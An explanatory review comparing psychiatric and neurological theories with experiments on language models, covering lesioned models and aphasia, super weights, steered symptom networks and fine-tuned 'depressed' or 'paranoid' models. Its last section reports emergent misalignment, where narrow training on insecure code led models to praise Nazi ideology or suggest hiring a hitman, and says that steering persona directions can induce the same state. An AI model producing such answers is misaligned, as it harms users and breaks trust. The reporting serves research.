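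Jardri and colleagues compared three models using a score that rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better. Simply adding the prior and the evidence scored 8,464. A model that could partly discount either source scored 5,293, and one that could also count each source repeatedly scored 1,220. In the fitted model, patients counted the evidence from the fish many more times than healthy people did, but counted the baskets about equally often. Patients who counted the fish more times tended to have more severe delusions (a correlation of 0.61) and hallucinations (0.47). Repeated counting of the baskets was instead associated with negative symptoms such as emotional withdrawal.

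These correlations come from 25 people and a long list of symptoms, so some may not hold up. The patients also gave the baskets less weight, which looks like a weak prior, but some patients may just have forgotten them. The baskets had disappeared by the time people answered, and participants with poorer working memory also gave them less weight. When all the red fish were in one lake, healthy people ignored the baskets, as they should, but the patients were still influenced by them, which does not look like a weak prior.

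Repeated counting also improved the fit for healthy people, so it can't be a sign of illness in itself. *Circular inference in bistable perception* proposes that it helps make an ambiguous figure seem to flip between two interpretations. *No increased circular inference in adults with high levels of autistic traits* gives some evidence that an excess of repeated counting is specific to psychosis, which matters because theorists have often attributed autism to overweighted sensory evidence too.

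### Are the priors too strong or too weak?

Powers and colleagues found that strong priors accompany hallucinations, while Adams and colleagues start from weak priors. There is good evidence for both views. Most people who look into a hollow mask see an ordinary face, because they expect faces to stick out, but patients with schizophrenia are less likely to see this illusion. When people have to guess which colour of bead is more common in a jar, patients with delusions tend to decide after seeing only a few beads. They are also more willing than others to change their minds when later beads suggest a different answer.

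This willingness is a problem for any account of delusions that relies only on weak priors. Weak priors may explain why a strange idea takes hold, but a person who revises his beliefs so easily should soon abandon it. Adams and colleagues therefore add a compensating step, in which the explanation for the strange signals becomes too precise. This step is plausible, but it means the theory explains conviction with strong priors rather than weak ones.

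Recent studies mostly favour strong priors, at least for perception. In *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures* (Tarasi and Romei, 2026), 80 healthy adults looked for faint circles in a checkerboard and another 62 judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Before each trial, a cue gave the odds, such as a 70% chance that a circle would appear. In both tasks, people who reported more psychosis-like experiences relied more on the cue and less on what they saw. In *Psychosis Risk is Associated with Increased Multimodal Reports of Socially Salient Content*, a study of over 800 adolescents and young adults, those at high clinical risk reported more faces and speech in degraded images and sounds, though explanations other than strong priors remain possible.

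The kind of expectation may matter as well. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* suggests that earlier results conflicted partly because some experiments supplied the expectation and others relied on expectations participants already had. Not all patients show an imbalance, either. In *Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is largely preserved in medicated post-acute individuals*, patients with schizophrenia combined sights and sounds according to their reliability, much as healthy people did. These patients were on medication and past the acute phase, so their inference may have been worse when they were more unwell.

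Even a clear imbalance between prior and evidence does not show which one is wrongly weighted. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* notes that the prior can dominate either because it is overconfident or because sensory evidence is underweighted. In the loudness example, raising P from 1 to 16 moved the estimate from 2 to 8. Leaving P at 1 and cutting S from 4 to 0.25 also gives 8. The estimate is more certain in the first case, where the total precision is 20, than in the second, where it is 1.25. The model that Powers and colleagues fitted has only one number for the balance between prior and evidence, so it can't distinguish the two faults.

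"Strong prior" can also mean several things, as Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025) show in *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*. They simulated people listening for a faint signal to see which faults would produce two well-replicated findings: people prone to hallucinations report more signals, and they are more confident when they report one that isn't there. Slow learning, which makes a person cling to old expectations, produced neither finding on its own. It produced both only when the simulated person also began with a bias towards hearing something. The model with this bias fits experiments in which people who hallucinate report extra signals even though the task gives them no reason to expect one.

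Four of the faults that Buck and colleagues simulated passed, including one that makes a person learn faster from the presence of a signal than from its absence. The usual listening tasks can't distinguish these four faults, so they propose a task that varies the chance of a signal separately from the reward for reporting one. Each fault should then produce a different pattern of answers. Some evidence already weighs against treating strong priors as generally rigid. *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* (2026) found that people revised their expectations faster when the material was personally threatening.

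### Does the answer depend on the level?

Sterzer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis*, suggest that priors might be weak at some levels of the brain's hierarchy and strong at others. In a common version, low-level perceptual expectations are weak, so odd signals get through, and high-level beliefs become rigid to explain them. This would explain why some patients resist illusions but hold fixed beliefs. *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal are related to psychosis* found that psychosis-prone people stuck to their first beliefs in a task where they could see all the evidence clearly, which fits this account.

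However, researchers disagree about which level has the strong prior and which has the weak one. The birdsong model has its weak prior at the upper level, where the common version puts the strong one. Powers and colleagues found strong priors about whether a tone had just sounded, which is a clearly perceptual belief. They also acknowledge that their ill participants' slowness to notice change could reflect either a strong prior that the world is stable or a weak prior about how much it varies. If researchers choose the level and the description after seeing the data, the proposal can fit almost any result.

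Tarasi and Romei made a riskier prediction. Before presenting their results, they argued that detecting faint circles depends more on early vision and judging motion more on decision-making, so psychosis-like traits should alter the influence of past trials differently in the two tasks. As predicted, the effects differed. People with more such traits showed less of the usual bias away from the previous stimulus in the circle task, and tended to avoid repeating their previous choice in the motion task. But the tasks differ in more than the level of processing they depend on, each task had a different group of participants, and the motion group reported few psychosis-like experiences.

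A specific version of the proposal can still be refuted. To test it, researchers would have to define in advance which expectations count as low-level, then measure several of them, along with high-level ones, in the same patients. If one low-level expectation were abnormally strong and another abnormally weak, level could not determine whether an expectation is too strong or too weak. *The promise of layer-specific neuroimaging for testing predictive coding theories of psychosis* recommends a more direct test, using brain scans that distinguish the layers of the cortex. If the theory is right, error signals in the superficial layers should grow and shrink with precision, and this scaling should be abnormal in psychosis.

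Sterzer and colleagues want more tests that could prove such predictions wrong. But they also describe predictive coding as a general theory of the brain, to be judged by whether it helps us understand psychosis, not by whether one abnormality explains psychosis. No single experiment on patients could refute a framework that general. Specific versions of it are easier to refute, and the one that equates a strong prior with slow learning has already failed in simulation.

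## What happens to language when parts of a large language model are removed?

Aphasia is a neurological disorder rather than a psychiatric one, but it allows the strictest comparison so far between damaged language models and patients. Clinicians have standard tests for aphasia, and researchers have large collections of patients' speech. Removing part of a network also imitates a stroke fairly literally, whereas nobody knows which fault to imitate in schizophrenia.

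### Small networks that misread words

People with deep dyslexia sometimes read a word as one with a related meaning, such as "apricot" for "peach". They also confuse words that look alike, such as "cat" and "cot". A single lesion was enough to produce both kinds of error in Hinton and Shallice's 1991 network, which turned the letters of a word into its meaning.

The network first computed a rough estimate of a word's meaning and then settled into the nearest attractor. Words that look alike produce similar estimates, and words with related meanings have attractors close together. Damage that shifts the boundaries between basins can therefore make the network confuse words that look alike or words with related meanings.

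In 1993 David Plaut and Tim Shallice used a similar network to study what Roll and colleagues call crossed deficits. One lesion harmed the network's performance on abstract words more than on concrete ones, and another did the reverse. Neuropsychologists had often taken such pairs as evidence that the brain has a separate module for each ability, but this network had no module for either kind of word. Likewise, if two lesions in a language model have opposite effects on grammar and meaning, the model need not have a separate module for each.

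Researchers built these networks to explain particular patients, so some resemblance was to be expected. Nobody designs a language model to break down like a stroke patient, so a close resemblance there would be more impressive.

### The parts that researchers remove

In the models discussed here, the attention mechanism in each layer has four tables of weights. The query and key tables determine which earlier words the model draws on, and the value and output tables determine what information it takes from them. The feed-forward network usually has three tables. The gate and up tables spread the activity at one position over a larger set of units, and the down table condenses the result. Each layer adds its results to a running total that passes through the whole model. If a researcher removes one layer's contribution, the other layers' contributions remain, although later layers receive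 a slightly different input.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network in each layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Researchers who want an analogue of brain regions find experts appealing because each expert is a distinct part that may have specialized during training.

### Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia in a model

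People with Broca's aphasia speak slowly and with effort, leave out grammatical words, and understand language relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but use wrong or invented words and convey little clear meaning. *Bridging Brains and Models* tried to produce both patterns in OLMoE, an open model with 16 layers of 64 experts each.

The researchers overwrote one expert at a time with random weights and retested the model. In the meaning test, the model rated how similar two sentences were, and before any damage its ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with people's. In the grammar test, it chose which of two sentences was correct, and the intact model got 75% right, where guessing would give 50%. For each test, the researchers then ranked the experts by how much the model's score fell without them, and damaged them in groups, starting with the most important. They spared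 four experts that ranked among the 15 most important for both tests.

Damaging the top tenth of the experts on the meaning list reduced the correlation to 0.11, and damaging the top tenth on the grammar list reduced accuracy to 57%. When asked how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, the model with damaged meaning experts offered to "understand the process of a process". The model with damaged grammar experts wrote "make of a classic classic classic classic classic peanut butter and jelly sandwich". The study compares these answers with those of a patient with Wernicke's aphasia, who said "she gets breasted food", and one with Broca's aphasia, who began, "The the bread. Jams. Peanut butter."

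The damaged model resembles a patient with Broca's aphasia less closely than it first appears. The patient gets the main ingredients across in fragments, while the model is stuck on one adjective. The division between grammar and meaning is also weak. Damaging 1,020 of the model's 1,024 experts lowered the grammar score, so nearly all of the 551 that lowered the meaning score must be on both lists. The two lesions differ only because the lists rank the experts in a different order. The study reports no comparison with damage to the same number of randomly chosen experts.

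It also simulated therapy by leaving the damaged experts unchanged and training the others on everyday dialogues. The grammar score regained 8 of the 18 points it had lost, and the meaning score regained about a quarter of its loss. Training on examples from the tests raised both scores above the original model's, with grammar reaching 99%. That is poor evidence of recovery, because an undamaged model given the same training might have improved just as much.

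In January 2026, Wang and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, added a random control and used a different method to choose which components to damage. For both OLMoE and OLMo, a similar model with ordinary feed-forward networks, they trained one copy on 313 speech samples from people with Broca's aphasia and another on 63 samples from people with Wernicke's. In each copy, they ranked the components by the size of their weights multiplied by how strongly training pushed on those weights. They then damaged the top 0.5% to 2% in the original model.

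They scored the models with the parts of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test, that work as text. It combines spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into a score out of 100, and anything below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so even a small decline would put them below the cutoff. Every kind of damage lowered the score, but damaging the components linked to either type of aphasia lowered it more than damaging the same number at random. When asked "How are you today?", OLMoE with Broca-linked damage answered only "Yes", and OLMo with Wernicke-linked damage answered, "You are not an AI model."

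The random control shows that the choice of components matters, but the combined score can't establish that the models had two different aphasias, because it measures severity. Clinicians tell Broca's from Wernicke's aphasia by the pattern across the subtests, such as poor fluency with good comprehension. In OLMo, the two lesions produced similarly low scores, and the damaged components had very similar roles in grammar tests. In OLMoE, the scores differed, but mainly because the Wernicke-linked lesion caused more severe impairment.

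Wang and colleagues also had a classifier judge which type of aphasia a text resembled, and it assigned 80% to 95% of the texts to the intended type. However, those texts came from the copies trained on patients' speech, not from the damaged models. The result shows that a language model can learn to imitate two kinds of patient, but not that damaging a model makes its language break down as a patient's does.

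### Matching individual patients

Whole categories of aphasia are crude targets, since two people with the same diagnosis can make very different errors. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, tried to match 278 stroke patients one by one. Each patient had named 175 pictures, and the researchers sorted the answers into seven categories. For a picture of a butterfly, these are:

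| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | butterfly |
| Related in meaning | moth |
| Related in sound | buttercup |
| Related in both | dragonfly |
| Unrelated word | table |
| Invented word | flitterfly |
| No response | silence, or a description |

The model was LLaVA 1.6, which can describe images. The researchers left its vision system alone and disturbed one of the 40 layers in its language model at a time. They used noise rather than removal:

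new weight = old weight × (1 + ε)

where ε is a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. This is heavy damage, since it reverses the sign of about 18% of the affected weights at the lowest setting and 31% at the highest. The researchers also varied the share of units affected, from 10% to 100%. That made 4,000 settings, and they ran each with 50 different random draws.

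For each patient, the researchers searched all 200,000 runs for the best fit. A category counted as matched if the model's number of answers in it differed from the patient's by no more than a person's own number usually varies between tests. The best run matched at least six of the seven categories for 97.8% of patients and all seven for 79.5%.

With so many runs to choose from, some would fit by luck. The attention-head search described earlier, which stopped when a classifier judged the output aphasic, has a similar weakness. When Yang and colleagues used each setting's typical result across its 50 draws instead of its best one, the share of patients with six matches fell to 55.8%. They also tested how much the combination of errors mattered. Five settings chosen at random included a six-category match for 34.9% of patients. When they shuffled each category separately, which preserved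 how common each error was but broke up the combinations, the figure was 25.8%. For matches in five categories, the real combinations had no advantage. The model's errors therefore do occur together somewhat as patients' errors do, but the evidence for this is much weaker than it appears from the 97.8% figure.

The model most clearly failed to reproduce sound-based errors. These were the patients' most common kind of wrong word, averaging 20 of 175 answers (11%), and 67 (38%) among patients who made mainly such errors. In the model, sound-based errors peaked at about 8% of answers, even in the most susceptible layer. Four of the six patients whom no run could match in six categories made mainly sound-based errors.

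Yang and colleagues explain that the model does not look words up by sound. When damage disturbs its choice of word, it often produces an invented string that sounds a little like the target, but seldom a real word that does. One of their few examples of a sound-based error is "Pair" for "pear", which would be correct if a patient said it aloud, because the two words sound the same.

Adding noise fitted patients better than removing units. In an earlier comparison with 81 patients, noise matched 81% of them on six categories, against 54% to 56% for two ways of silencing units. This would be consistent with injured tissue that survives but works badly. However, the two silencing methods differ only in implementation, yet they matched 26.5% and 6.7% of patients on all seven categories. Such a large gap between supposedly equivalent lesions is a reason not to draw strong biological conclusions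 from the ranking.

### Scoring every symptom

Roll and colleagues assessed damaged models and patients with the same symptom checklist. Their random mask, described earlier, sets each weight in one table of one layer to 0 with probability *s* and otherwise leaves it unchanged. They used values of *s* from 0.25 to 1 and did not strengthen the remaining weights to compensate. They applied the mask to all seven tables in every layer of five models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about 1 billion parameters. They then prompted the models to tell a story, describe a scene, answer simple questions or repeat a phrase.

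This produced 112,426 outputs. The 6,000 human texts included 1,000 from each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without it. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored everything. Each figure below is the average rate of the symptoms in a group:

| Symptoms | Human texts | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 17.6% | 4.4% |
| Grammar | 18.5% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | 13.9% | 1.4% |
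| Speech sounds | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Repetition, stock phrases and going off topic | 15.1% | 32.3% |

Trouble finding words, perhaps the most typical complaint in aphasia, appeared in 22.2% of the human texts but 0.3% of the models' outputs. Repetition loops were more common in the models' outputs (43.4%) than in the human texts (10.9%).

The models' symptoms also mostly don't cluster into syndromes the way people's do. In a smaller set of texts scored by human experts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, compared with three in models. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did.

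In another test, which did not use the checklist, Roll and colleagues measured the probability that an intact model and two damaged ones assigned to real speech from 50 people with aphasia and 50 without. If the damage had made the model's language more like a patient's, the damaged models should have assigned relatively higher probability to the patients' speech. But the gap between the groups stayed almost the same.

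The intact models' own faults complicate these results and weaken both sides of the argument. When the prompts asked for a story or description, the intact models scored 32.3% on repetition, stock phrases and going off topic, and the damaged ones scored 33.4%. Much of the inhuman profile was therefore present before any damage. One likely cause is that the program always chose the most probable next token, which encourages loops. With more random choices and a penalty for repetition, the loops from one kind of feed-forward damage disappeared. The averages also include many lesions that did little harm. But loops alone can't explain why the models so rarely showed the grammatical and word-finding problems common in patients.

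The scores also depend on which language model assigns them. When Roll and colleagues had a second model score a sample, it agreed with Gemini on 93.6% of the judgements, but a third model's agreement was barely above chance. The broad contrast with humans is therefore more trustworthy than the rate of any one symptom.

### Which part, and how deep

Removing feed-forward weights made a model more likely to write unclearly, use stock phrases and drift off topic. Damaging attention shifted the balance towards problems with fluency and the form of words. Removing the gate table from Gemma's first layer turned a description of a boy pushing a girl into a string of "the". Removing the key table from a middle layer made the model repeat the sentence about the boy again and again.

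The effect of the damage depends on its location. Removing all the key tables from the first 13 layers of Gemma shortened its answers from 27 words to about three, while removing the same number of weights at random left their length unchanged.

However, the difference between attention and feed-forward damage is small on average, about as large as the effect of moving from one level of severity to the next. A classifier given the symptom profile of a single lesion in a model it had not seen identified the damaged mechanism only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The difference between the two kinds of damage was about twice as large when the researchers removed a whole table.

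The effects also depended on the depth of the damage. Missing grammatical endings, missing function words and very short sentences were most common after damage to the earliest layers. Several problems of meaning also peaked with damage in the first half of the model, while false starts and malformed words peaked with damage a little past the middle. Damage in the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect. The order of these peaks is surprising if one expects a model to process the form of words before their meaning. Roll and colleagues speculate that the model determines grammar and meaning early, then works out the wording in later layers.

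LLaVA was also more vulnerable to damage in its early layers. On average, it named 20% of the pictures correctly with its first layer disturbed and 72% with its last. Early damage mostly led to no response or invented words, while late damage gradually shifted its answers from correct words to related words and then to invented ones. Naoe and colleagues' pruned Japanese model likewise made fewer language errors when the damage was in later layers. An early fault passes through more layers, so it can disrupt more of them.

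Models trained to follow instructions showed 81% fewer symptoms than the same models without this training, but the relative frequencies of the symptoms were similar (a correlation of 0.86). Instruction training may make a model more resistant to damage. Much of the difference may also have existed before any parts were removed, because a model without this training tends to continue a prompt rather than answer it, and the checklist can count that as going off topic.

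### How both sides can be right

Roll and colleagues found some of the resemblances that the other teams report. A lesion can look more like one type of aphasia than another and still look very little like either. These invented figures show how:

| Symptom | Broca's aphasia | Wernicke's aphasia | Damaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing grammatical words | 60% | 20% | 6% |
| Unclear meaning | 30% | 70% | 2% |
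| Repetition loops | 10% | 10% | 45% |

Of the two aphasias, the model more closely resembles Broca's, because it has more problems with grammar than with meaning. But it mostly repeats itself, and no clinician would mistake it for a patient with either condition.

The comparison used a similarity score based on which symptoms are relatively common, regardless of how many there are overall. A score of 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. Broca's aphasia most resembled damage in the gate table (0.67), and Wernicke's most resembled damage in the up table (0.59), but neither result was strong enough to rule out chance after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The only result that was strong enough was the similarity between key damage and anomic aphasia (0.81), a mild form in which people mainly struggle to find words. Even that similarity is hard to interpret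 as aphasia, because key damage was also the closest match for texts from healthy people (0.70).

The studies also differed in what they damaged. Wang and colleagues damaged components throughout the model that were linked to a type of aphasia, while Roll and colleagues damaged one table in one layer at a time. A more selective lesion might produce a more human profile, so the stricter study does not rule out the earlier claims. It also does not contradict the picture-naming result, which concerns only single words and does not imply that the model and the patient fail for the same reason.

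Researchers could settle the disagreement fairly directly by applying the full checklist to Wang and colleagues' damaged models, subtracting the symptoms that the intact versions also show, and using settings that don't encourage loops. Until someone does, the evidence favours Roll and colleagues' view that aphasic syndromes depend on how the human brain learns and processes language. If damage to any language system produced these syndromes, these models should have shown them more often.

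### Robust to losing a layer, fragile to losing a weight

Larger models withstand more damage. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, Roll and colleagues could remove components from a single layer without any detectable symptom, and they saw an effect only when they damaged several layers at once. When they removed a quarter of the gate weights from those layers, 41% of answers contained repetition loops, compared with 2% after the same damage to the key tables. The running total that passes through the model helps explain this robustness, because the remaining layers can often do without one layer's contribution.

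But removing a single weight can make some models fail. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found individual weights whose removal raised perplexity about a thousandfold and reduced accuracy on test questions to the level of guessing. According to Apple's *The Super Weight*, a summary of the same research, the original Llama-7B has one such weight, in the down table of an early layer. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than this one, did little harm.

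The super weight produces a huge activity in one channel of the running total. The running total, which protects a model against the loss of a layer, also carries this activity through the later layers, whatever the prompt. Among other effects, the activity lowers the probability of very common words such as "the". When the super weight is removed, those words become far more probable and meaningful words become less probable.

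Later work confirms the finding for some models but not all. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed weights that the original researchers had located, and all five models collapsed. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from about 10 to 42,024, but it still answered 60.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, down from 73.3%. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss a breakdown that is obvious in free text.

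In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues removed the largest weights and found no effect. This is only weak evidence that those models have no super weights, because the original work had already shown that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. The better method is to look for the spikes in activity that a super weight causes. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) used this method on several models, including Llama-3.2-1B, one of the five, and describes a substantial loss of performance after removal.

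In Wesel (2025), *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a company's blog post about its own tests, most mixture-of-experts models remained coherent after losing their suspected super weights. The exception was Qwen3-MoE, which broke down only after losing three weights, each in a different expert. Its garbled samples were generated at a very high temperature. At ordinary settings, the damaged model often ended its message immediately.

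*What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V2-Lite averaged 58.0% on nine tasks after two particular experts out of its 1,664 were removed, compared with 66.8% after two others from the same layers were removed. OLMoE had no expert whose removal had such a large effect, so the aphasia results in that model probably don't come from damaging one indispensable part.

The effect of removing a part may also depend on how the model generates text. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in and revises many positions instead of writing strictly from left to right. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a single channel made LLaDA-8B repeat itself in loops on every prompt, while removing the most active channel from Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy only slightly.

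Super weights could also distort lesion experiments. If a table contains one, a random mask that removes a quarter of the table's weights has a one-in-four chance of removing it, so two lesions of the same nominal severity could have very different results. A random control that removed only a small share of the model would usually leave the super weight intact. Roll and colleagues used one random mask for most of their partial lesions, and results varied considerably in a follow-up with several masks. Nobody has checked whether super weights were responsible, but researchers could test this by locating them first, then running each lesion once with them intact and once with them removed.

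## Can a language model get stuck in an abnormal state?

Most psychiatric patients have not lost brain tissue. A man may become depressed when he loses his job and stay depressed long after he finds another. To imitate this in a language model, a researcher has to induce an abnormal state in an intact model and check whether it persists after the intervention ends. Researchers have tried to induce such states by steering a model's internal activity, training it further, and talking to it.

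### Symptoms that keep each other going

The steering experiment started from the network theory of psychopathology, which is associated with the psychologist Denny Borsboom. The theory holds that the symptoms of depression cause each other, whereas the conventional view is that an underlying illness causes them all, much as an infection causes a fever and a cough. In an example from *Perceived Causal Networks*, poor sleep takes away pleasure, the loss of pleasure leads to feelings of worthlessness, and those feelings disturb sleep again. A loop like this could keep a depression going after the event that triggered it has passed.

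Whether it does depends on how strongly the symptoms affect each other. Suppose that each of three symptoms switches on when the pressure on it reaches 1. Outside stress puts the same pressure on all three, and every active symptom adds some pressure to the other two. With these invented numbers, the network behaves as follows:

| Pressure each active symptom adds | Stress that starts the symptoms | Stress below which they stop |
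|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | They never stop |

In the last row, each symptom receives 1.2 from the other two, enough to keep it on without any stress. Hysteresis means that stress must fall well below the level that triggered a switch for the system to switch back. According to *Modeling brain, symptom, and behavior in the winds of change*, the theory predicts lasting illness only in strongly connected networks.

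The network theory's weak point is the evidence that symptoms cause one another. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* notes that supporters justify these connections partly by common sense; for example, it seems reasonable that insomnia would cause fatigue. In a language model, a researcher can switch on one symptom and measure the effect on the others. This is a proper test of causation, but only for the connections between symptoms in a system that learned about them from text.

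### Twelve symptoms in twelve models

A group of researchers looked for such a network in twelve models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, in work first released in 2025 and later revised. They chose six symptoms of depression (depressed mood, low self-esteem, negative bias, guilt, risk avoidance and self-harm) and six of mania (manic mood, grandiosity, positive bias, lack of remorse, risk-seeking and hostility). They left out symptoms that a model can't have, such as disturbed sleep, so they couldn't have found the textbook loop.

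For each symptom, the researchers found a direction along which the model's activity increased as sentences expressed the symptom more intensely. They could then measure the symptom by the activity along that direction, or induce it by steering the model along the same direction.

The model answered the same 30 questions in each of 50 rounds. Some were directly about a symptom ("Are you generally sad and depressed?") and others were about related matters, such as energy or how to respond to criticism. With each question, the model received its previous round's answers to the other 29, but not to the question itself, so it could not just repeat its earlier answer. The researchers steered the model towards one symptom, but only while it answered the four questions closest to that symptom. They stopped steering after round 25.

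Steering one symptom also raised others, and the raised activity continued after the steering stopped. The depressive symptoms mostly activated each other, and so did the manic ones, forming two separate clusters. Larger models had more and stronger connections between symptoms.

The researchers then tried to correct the models with instructions that ordered them to respond normally, promised reward for normal answers and punishment for abnormal ones, or asked them to act like a neutral AI. These instructions only partly suppressed the symptoms when the earlier answers showed several at once, but worked much better when the answers showed a single symptom, even though the total amount of symptom activity was similar. Larger models followed the instructions better overall, but the extra resistance from having several symptoms at once grew with model size.

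### Is the state in the model or in its earlier answers?

After round 25, the researchers no longer steer the model, and its weights are the same as before the experiment. Only the text of the previous answers passes from one round to the next, which the researchers rely on to work out which symptom causes which. The abnormal state must therefore persist through that text. If someone replaced the answers from round 25 with answers from an unsteered run, the model would be in the same position as one that had never been steered.

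The test of corrective instructions supports this reading. To compare the models fairly, the researchers gave all twelve the same sets of earlier answers, which three of the larger models had written, so nine models were reading abnormal answers that another model had produced. Because the abnormal state can be passed between models as text, it is not a lasting condition inside any of them.

The loop still depends on the model's weights. It continues only because they make the model tend to give hopeless answers about its abilities after reading hopeless answers about its mood. A useful follow-up would be to replace some of the 29 answers with normal ones and see how many it takes to break the loop.

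The instructions also encouraged symptoms by telling the model that it was "capable of subjective experience" and asking it to describe its experiences and beliefs. This makes the results a poor guide to how a model behaves on ordinary tasks, though it doesn't explain why some symptoms spread to particular others.

The researchers consider three other explanations. They accept that the models are matching patterns in their training text, but argue that their network describes the mechanism that produces this result. They reject the idea that the model is playing a character, because "persona" is too loose a term to give a testable prediction. The third explanation is that the model merely tends to stay consistent. They argue that this would make it persist most strongly in answers that all express one symptom, since those are the most consistent. Most models with fewer than 4 billion parameters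 behaved this way, but the larger ones did the opposite.

The last reply is the best of the three, but it does not rule out the second explanation, that the model is continuing a character. Novels and online forums are full of people who are sad, guilty and afraid of risk, but few who answer every question with the same symptom. A model that is good at continuing characters should therefore keep up the first kind more firmly, and larger models should be better at this. One way to test the character explanation is to give a model a vivid character with no symptoms, such as a cheerful pirate. If the explanation is right, that character's answers should also persist for 25 rounds and resist correction. The researchers acknowledge that they have not cleanly ruled out every alternative.

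### Training a model to be suspicious or withdrawn

Further training changes the weights, as hyperlearning did in DISCERN, so its effects carry over into new conversations. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained two models to make the choices a depressed or paranoid person might make.

Milano and Marocco had another language model write everyday situations based on the criteria in DSM-5, the standard American diagnostic manual. In one, a neighbour looks at your house, and a paranoid response is to conclude that he is monitoring you and close the blinds. Each situation came with two healthy and two unhealthy options. They trained the model to output only the number of an unhealthy option, so it had no training in writing gloomy or suspicious sentences. They used 1,000 examples for depression and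 1,000 for paranoia, and trained a healthy version of each model to pick the healthy options.

The training affected the sentences the models wrote as well as their choices. When the healthy Llama model continued "I feel", its most probable next word was "grateful", at 40%. The depressed version favored "tired", "sad" and "nothing". In ambiguous situations, such as people talking quietly nearby, the paranoid Llama model gave threatening interpretations a mean probability of 89%, compared with 18% for the healthy version.

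The 89% is less surprising than it looks, because choosing a threatening interpretation is almost exactly what the model was trained to do. The comparison with the healthy version also exaggerates the change, since that version was trained in the opposite direction. The results from the unfinished sentences are better evidence, because the model was trained only to give numbers.

The change might also have been a general slide towards negative answers. To check, Milano and Marocco trained further versions of the Qwen model to choose either at random or negatively, without reference to any disorder. They then measured how much probability each version gave to the unhealthy answers on questionnaires for depression and paranoia:

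| What the model learned to choose | Depression | Paranoia |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy actions | 13% | 15% |
| Withdrawn actions | 88% | 26% |
| Suspicious actions | 23% | 92% |
| Negative actions of any kind | 82% | 66% |
| Random actions | 32% | 36% |

The paranoid version is clearly distinct. The depressed version differs from the generally negative one mainly in being less paranoid, because their depression scores are too close to separate with confidence. The depressed models also scored about 0.80 out of 1 for anxiety, which Milano and Marocco call moderate. This may be realistic, since depression and anxiety often occur together in people, but it isn't evidence that the induced state is specific to depression.

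Training also clearly changed the models' predictions on subjects unrelated to psychology. Milano and Marocco compared the next-word probabilities of the healthy and unhealthy versions using a divergence measure that is 0 when the probabilities are identical. For the depressed Llama model, the divergence averaged 0.88 on unfinished sentences about the self or other people and 0.50 on unrelated factual ones such as "The capital of France is". For the paranoid version, the averages were 0.83 and 0.22. The exact ratios are uncertain because the test used only ten sentences of each kind.

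When asked whether people were trying to harm it, a trained model replied that its boss had been giving it the silent treatment. Since a language model has no boss, the answer makes sense only as the words of a human character. The training may therefore have selected a kind of speaker that the model had already learned from text. When Milano and Marocco told the original Qwen model to act paranoid, it kept adding reminders that it was an AI. They take this contrast as evidence that the trained models are not performing a role, but it could equally mean that training makes a role harder to drop.

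We can learn little about the causes of paranoia from this experiment, because the unhealthy choices were in the training data from the start, just as the speech of people with aphasia was in the data Wang and colleagues used to train their copies of OLMo. The experiment does show that a habit of choosing can spread into language that was not practised. Milano and Marocco leave open how long the change would last and whether more training could reverse it.

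### When a narrow lesson changes everything

Training can change a model's character even when the training data has nothing to do with character. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose solutions contained security flaws that the answers did not mention. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave harmful answers to selected questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time, such as praising Nazi ideology or suggesting hiring a hitman to deal with a husband. The original GPT-4o never gave harmful answers to these questions. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same training.

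This effect is called emergent misalignment. The harmful answers largely disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class, so the flawed code alone doesn't produce the effect. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learns from the apparent intention behind the code. Training that makes a model more likely to write like a programmer who secretly plants flaws would also make it more likely to write like that person on other subjects.

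Later work partly supports this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's activity that exist before the extra training and are shared across four unrelated kinds of training data. Removing activity in these directions throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Steering a model that had received no extra training, by adding activity in these directions, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. So steering can produce the same state as training, and training makes that state last.

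It is still odd that a model learns a broad change when a narrow one would do. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes earlier findings that different kinds of narrow training converge on the same general solution, which is more stable and fits the training data better than a solution limited to the task. This is loosely like a memory network settling into an attractor, except that the weights settle rather than the activity.

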